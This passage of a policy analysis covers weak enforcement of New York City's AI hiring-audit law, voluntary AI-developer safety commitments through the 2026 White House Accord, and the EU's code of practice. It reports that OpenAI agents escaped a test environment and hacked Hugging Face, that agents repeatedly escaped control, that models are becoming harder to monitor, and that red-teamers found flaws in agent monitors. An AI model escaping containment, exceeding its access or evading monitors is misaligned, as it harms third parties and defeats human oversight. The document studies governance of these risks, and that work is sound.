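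The compliance rate therefore can't be calculated, because 18 employers posted audits but it isn't known how many used covered tools and so owed one. The rate would be 100% if only those 18 used covered tools, but 6% if 300 employers did.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside the companies could check those claims. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool, so a published audit doesn't prove that the law applies.

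Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that hiring software needs auditing, but they gain little by claiming that their clients suppress the results.

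Even the published ratios may be too high. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and showed that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 depending on what those applicants' race or sex was.

### Did many employers use covered tools?

A more innocent explanation for the low numbers is that few employers used tools that met DCWP's definition, even though hiring software is common. Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace* reports that 63% of participating New Jersey employers in a 2024 Rutgers University survey used AI-enabled tools to recruit or make hiring decisions. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* cites studies that put the figure at about 75% among large companies. But a recruiter who glances at a score before reading the application is probably outside the law, and so is a company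 that uses software only to find people and invite them to apply.

The law also seems to have led some employers to stop using the tools it covers. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes a broader move away from these tools. Dropping the tools would not necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

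Limited use of covered tools probably explains much of this, but it cannot explain all of it if auditors are right that some clients paid for audits of covered tools and kept the audits private.

### What the state's auditors found

DCWP could find out more easily than the students because it could question employers. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

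DCWP was supposed to learn of violations through complaints, but it received hardly any. In January 2024 a spokesman said there had been none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports only two complaints in the two years that the Comptroller examined.

Part of the problem was the city's telephone hotline. When state auditors called it with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, though that figure is rough because they made only about a dozen calls. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The main difficulty, which a better hotline would not have solved, is that rejected applicants seldom know whether software screened them. DCWP's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but applicants are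 unlikely to know either if the employer unlawfully sent no notice.

DCWP looked beyond complaints once, when it reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

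The 17 violations were potential, not proven, but the gap still suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial. The comparison also covers only employers that had already published audits, because DCWP chose the companies from lists of such employers compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore provides no evidence about employers that hadn't published audits.

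DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build that expertise (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025)). She described its approach as "education-first". But the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to provide technical help, and DCWP rarely asked for it, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

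The law also may not have forced DCWP to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that it gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. The Comptroller's reading seems more convincing, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint first, and DCWP had reviewed the 32 companies without one.

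DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had barely looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations that the state's auditors had identified. The first two would have done the most to reach employers that had published nothing.

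### Why silence was the cheapest choice

An employer that complies with the law pays for an audit of its covered tool and publishes figures that a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use against it. Publishing doesn't protect the employer from a discrimination claim, whereas EPA's Audit Policy rewarded disclosure. Publishing also made an employer more likely to be checked, because DCWP chose the 32 companies it checked from those that had published.

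The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, though easy to exaggerate. A tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 in the first federal settlement over biased hiring software. Its software had automatically rejected older applicants, which a Local Law 144 audit would not have revealed because those audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

If the employer says nothing, it avoids these costs and takes a very small risk. Suppose the city has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it in a given year and would then impose the full $547,500. The expected fine is about $550, which is almost certainly less than the price of an audit. Doubling the maximum fine would raise the expected fine to only about $1,100.

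The law defines the tools it covers narrowly, which gives an employer a plausible reason to publish nothing. The employer judges for itself whether the law applies, so it doesn't have to state that reason to anyone, and DCWP is unlikely to ask because enforcement depends on complaints. Even an employer acting in good faith may publish nothing, because a lawyer who is unsure whether the definition covers a tool would see much more risk in publishing than in waiting.

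Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also recommend that employers send their audits, in a standard format, to one public collection. The broader definition would remove employers' easiest excuse for not publishing an audit. But it would also require audits of some tools that hardly affect who gets hired, and it would remove an incentive for employers to rely less on software. DCWP would still have to find the employers that didn't submit an audit.

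### A more aggressive agency in 2026

DCWP has changed since the Comptroller's report. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, was its commissioner by January 2026. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, and in September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The division should help fill the gap in expertise that Mayuga described. DCWP has also warned firms against using algorithms in ways that harm consumers or workers.

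Hiring software does not seem to have been the first priority. The mayor's early orders concentrated on hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. The agency's $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September concerned workers' pay. DLA Piper, a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt, whose company offers help with bias audits, tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement of Local Law 144. They may be right, but they also stand to gain business if employers believe them.

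Rules are easier to enforce when the people they protect can see what happened to them, as the DoorDash settlement shows. DoorDash must set up a system for workers to send trip details directly to DCWP's new division, which can then look for violations. Delivery workers know which company they worked for and what it paid them, but rejected job applicants usually don't know that software screened them. DCWP would therefore have to start by asking employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the results.

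## Promises by AI developers to governments, 2023 to 2026

No law required AI developers to keep most of the safety promises they made to governments, whereas New York could fine employers that ignored its audit law. The main rounds of promises were at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities (known as red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.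 The other commitments covered identifying AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can do, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

The companies' commitments to the White House were only three pages long. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The White House created no way of checking what the companies did.

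*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess from outside the companies whether they had kept their promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the promise to protect model weights, the three indicators were whether the company had security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company scored one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise.

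| Company | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | All 30 indicators | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 67% |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | No | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | No | 50% each | 0% |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 0% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | 37% each | 0% |
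| Apple | No | 13% | 0% |
| Average | | 53% | 17% |

Two of the researchers separately scored every company and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, largely because the promises were vague. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without specifying how. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

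### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and security teams have good reason not to describe their defences. The 17% average for protecting model weights therefore doesn't mean that companies failed to protect them. But each of the three security indicators had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that scored zero did nothing or just didn't disclose what it did, much as the students who searched for New York's missing audits couldn't tell why they were missing.

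Some scores are too generous. Eight of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, yet they automatically received all four points for identifying such content, worth 13 percentage points of a company's total score.

A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what the companies were doing before they signed. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. A company could therefore score highly even if its promise did not change what it did.

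Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six members had the six highest scores, averaging about 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. But the members also include the developers with the largest safety teams and the most public attention, and they might have outscored the others without joining. Large, well-known firms were also the most likely to join Responsible Care, but joining did not make their plants cleaner.

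Most leading American developers signed the commitments, so even a better-designed study would have few similar companies that hadn't signed to compare them with. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, that each company report six months after signing what it did to meet each promise and whether it would have done so anyway. Each company would be assessing itself, but it would have to make specific claims that employees and journalists could dispute.

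### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

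The deadline made the promise to publish easy to check. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. Magic, an American start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish it until August 2025. Nvidia published a framework in early 2025.

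*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of these frameworks and gave them between 8% and 35%. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said at what point it would pause development, and the assessment faulted OpenAI for lacking a risk committee. Companies thus published many frameworks on time under the Seoul commitments, but most of the frameworks left out the hardest decisions. The assessment was stricter than Wang and colleagues' rubric because it judged the quality of each framework, not just whether the company had one.

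An outside expert who reads a company's reasoning can find problems that would not show up on either kind of scorecard. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other objections, METR thought that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic would still earn a full point for publishing the report on a yes-or-no scorecard. It also deserves some credit for submitting the report to a reviewer that was free to criticise it.

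### The White House Accord of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

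The Accord sets out four layers of control. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced dates for parts of each layer, which Reuters reported:

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
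| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

This improves on 2023, when the companies promised many actions but no independent check on whether they carried them out. The dates also let anyone ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the White House announced no deadline for the auditor's report, and under the Accord the report goes to the company's board, not the public.

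The Accord also lets each company set the standard for its own audit. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that sets low goals for its controls can therefore pass easily. Responsible Care's certifiers had the same problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a method of testing.

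A company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and earlier that month he had called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The six signatories had little reason to fear that he would ask Congress for the harsher measures that Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depends on.

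### When keeping a promise means falling behind

In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one of the industry's strongest promises. If tests showed that a model was close to having certain dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help to someone building a biological weapon, the company would delay its release until it had safeguards in place. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described the policy at the time and quoted a sceptic, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. He said that without hard constraints, a company could easily persuade itself to cut its testing "a little bit short" to keep up with competitors.

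Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The deterrence inequality helps explain why a pledge to pause is so hard to keep. When Anthropic first made its pledge, keeping it required almost no sacrifice because no model was dangerous enough to trigger it. A developer gives up more by pausing as its models become more capable, and more still if a rival is only weeks behind and would take its customers. Rivals that use similar methods tend to reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, so developers have the most to lose from pausing when the public most needs them to pause.

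A reasonable argument for the new policy is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the public faces much the same danger and the careful developer loses its influence. A conditional promise that a company will keep may also be better than an absolute one that it will break. But the condition is hard to check because Anthropic judges how large its own lead is. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race. An agreement among rivals could solve this problem, but none of the Accord's four layers commits anyone to pause.

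Other promises are hard to hold a company to because outsiders cannot see whether it has kept them. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety work, but Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, claimed that it had not kept the pledge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by reaffirming it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not tell who was right without seeing how OpenAI divided its computing power among its teams.

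*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model in September 2026 because of safety concerns. The delay came after months of embarrassing disclosures and during a federal investigation, so OpenAI had an unusual amount to lose from another failure. It suggests that a company will sometimes give up a commercial advantage when enough people are watching, but it is poor evidence that a written promise led OpenAI to wait.

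### Letting evaluators inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside experts work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with roughly the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There was already some evidence that this kind of access is useful. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's index of its own work.

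The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

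Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

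OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and their access is considerably narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, METR is studying a single large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the evaluators' own announcements also describe these limits.

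The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether voluntary promises work, because only someone inside the company can see whether they are carried out. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

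Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other staff a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

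Both companies still choose their evaluators, a choice that the Gujarat trial took away from audited firms. Anthropic first chose Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits that fund their own work avoid part of this conflict, but they still depend on the developer for access and may worry about losing it. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated auditors' readings, but nobody has arranged for a second team to repeat an embedded evaluation.

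### When a broken promise is against the law

A voluntary promise can become partly enforceable once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Even if no law requires a developer to test its models in an isolated environment, the developer may break the law if it tells customers that it does so and it doesn't.

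For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct. If the company violates the order, the agency can seek large penalties. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not say whether it had found any violation. It later subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Marketing materials are relevant in a deception case because the agency has to compare what a company told the public with what it did.

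On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a state law against unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company actually failed to follow its own policies, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

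A court has yet to test these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones.

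Deception law penalises a company for misdescribing its conduct, however safe or dangerous that conduct is, which limits its use in enforcing safety promises. Prosecutors can prove that a specific claim such as "we monitor every test" is false, but they would struggle with "we take safety seriously". They may also find it hard to show that a promise about testing influenced consumers, since few people choose a chatbot based on the developer's safety framework. And a company can usually abandon a promise lawfully if it does so openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

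This could lead companies to promise less. A lawyer who reads California's complaint may well advise a developer to replace the specific assurances on its website with vague ones. California's suit partly avoids this problem by also claiming that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public. That claim does not depend on what the company promised, so a developer could not escape it by making no promises.

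The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that Trump created to keep the United States ahead in AI. He might use that position to press companies on safety, but the task force's purpose gives him a reason to be lenient with them.

### Whether voluntary accords are worth having

Speed is the clearest advantage of a voluntary accord. The White House produced its Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, whereas New York took 20 months to start enforcing its audit law after passing it. Voluntary schemes are also easier to revise than laws, which is useful while nobody knows the best way to test a group of AI agents.

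These promises can also lead to real improvements. Under a voluntary agreement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the government team found two new security flaws and, by combining them with another kind of attack, could take over the agent's session about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in a secure product. Still, outsiders found a specific weakness that OpenAI had missed, which is better evidence of a benefit than a point on a scorecard.

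Defenders also see accords as a first draft of legislation. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues, and the Accord suggests that it may later "make sense to codify these steps". The European Union's code of practice and several American state laws already build on the safety frameworks that companies first published voluntarily.

In all three rounds, the promises were vague and companies judged their own compliance, which are the usual complaints about voluntary accords. Governments could fix both faults fairly easily by writing more precise promises and requiring companies to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend both changes, and also advise governments to tailor promises to what each company does. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, asked companies that mostly didn't develop models to protect model weights.

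It is harder to stop the largest companies from shaping the rules to suit themselves. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so six companies, five of which compete to build the most capable models, will help define what counts as a good audit. They can easily afford an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, while a smaller rival may struggle if a later law requires all three. They also have reason to leave out the requirements they would find most burdensome, such as having to pause development or accept an auditor they did not choose. If Congress copied the Accord into law as it stands, a regulator could punish a company for having no auditor but not for hiring a lenient one.

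## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice is backed by a law, whereas the White House could only ask companies to keep their promises. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The code describes one way to meet those duties, and developers are free to reject it. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

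Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the Act's safety duties cover any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants it a waiver.

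### What signing offers and what refusing costs

Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers. When it invited companies to sign, the Commission also said its enforcement would focus on whether signatories followed the code. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

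A developer that refuses to sign the code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the code, so the code serves as a standard even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that such a developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

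The main burden on a developer that refuses to sign the code is the time its lawyers and engineers spend answering the AI Office's questions, which depends on how many the office has the staff to ask.

### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also published frameworks, but no regulator had the power to question them.

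Model testers need enough access, computing power and time. This may include access to a version with few safeguards, and the code recommends allowing at least 20 business days for testing before release. The signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The signatory chooses these evaluators and first judges whether the exemption applies, so the chapter shares weaknesses with Gujarat's old audit system and New York's hiring law.

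Signatories state which attackers they will protect their models against. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat.

Other measures deal with the conflict between safety staff and executives. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, give risk managers independence and enough resources, and reward them for estimating risk correctly. They also promise not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

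Kodama and Chen list the deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the AI Office:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

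The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office can easily tell whether a report is late, but it will find it harder to judge whether an evaluator had "adequate" access, because that depends on the model and the risk.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. It included Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, but not well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

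Anthropic said the code reflected principles it had long supported. Google signed despite concerns that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

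Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is partly fair, since a code that spells out general duties is bound to mention measures the law does not. But refusing leaves Meta with more uncertainty, because it has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough. Meta probably cared more about keeping its freedom to choose those measures than about legal certainty.

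The American government also objected. Bertuzzi reports that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### A British precedent for explaining instead of complying

British listed companies have worked under a similar rule, known as "comply or explain", since the 1990s. A company either follows the country's corporate governance code or tells its shareholders which provisions it has not followed and why.

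*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined how 245 non-financial companies used this freedom between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained little information. The problem persisted after the study, and in 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, published guidance on writing better explanations.

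The rise in compliance doesn't prove that companies became better governed. A company may adopt a provision that doesn't suit it just to avoid explaining itself. Companies also risk little by giving a poor explanation, because a shareholder with a small stake gains almost nothing by challenging it.

Meta has to explain itself to a regulator that can demand documents and test its models, which should make an empty explanation riskier. But developers send their explanations to the Commission, whereas British companies publish theirs. Investors, journalists and rival companies can't point out flaws in a developer's explanation unless somebody publishes it, so its quality depends heavily on the AI Office's expertise.

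The AI Office has some of that expertise, but little for the size of the task. Before it gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office was to spend the first year helping developers comply, especially those that followed the code.

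Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models and require developers to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

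The Commission can therefore escalate from asking a developer questions to removing its model from the market, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The Commission's procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026. They let a developer see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, so a fine is unlikely to come quickly.

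### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman said the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

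Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The AI Office therefore questioned both signatories of the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers that had not signed it.

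The safety questions covered companies' practices as well as their documents. Nemko Digital describes questions about how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is especially useful because a developer can hire a good evaluator and then ignore its advice. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

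It is unclear whether companies had to answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. In any case, a developer that refused to answer questions about its models would make an evaluation more likely.

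On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Both companies had told the Commission about their best-known incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A short reporting deadline does little to help in such cases, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

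In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

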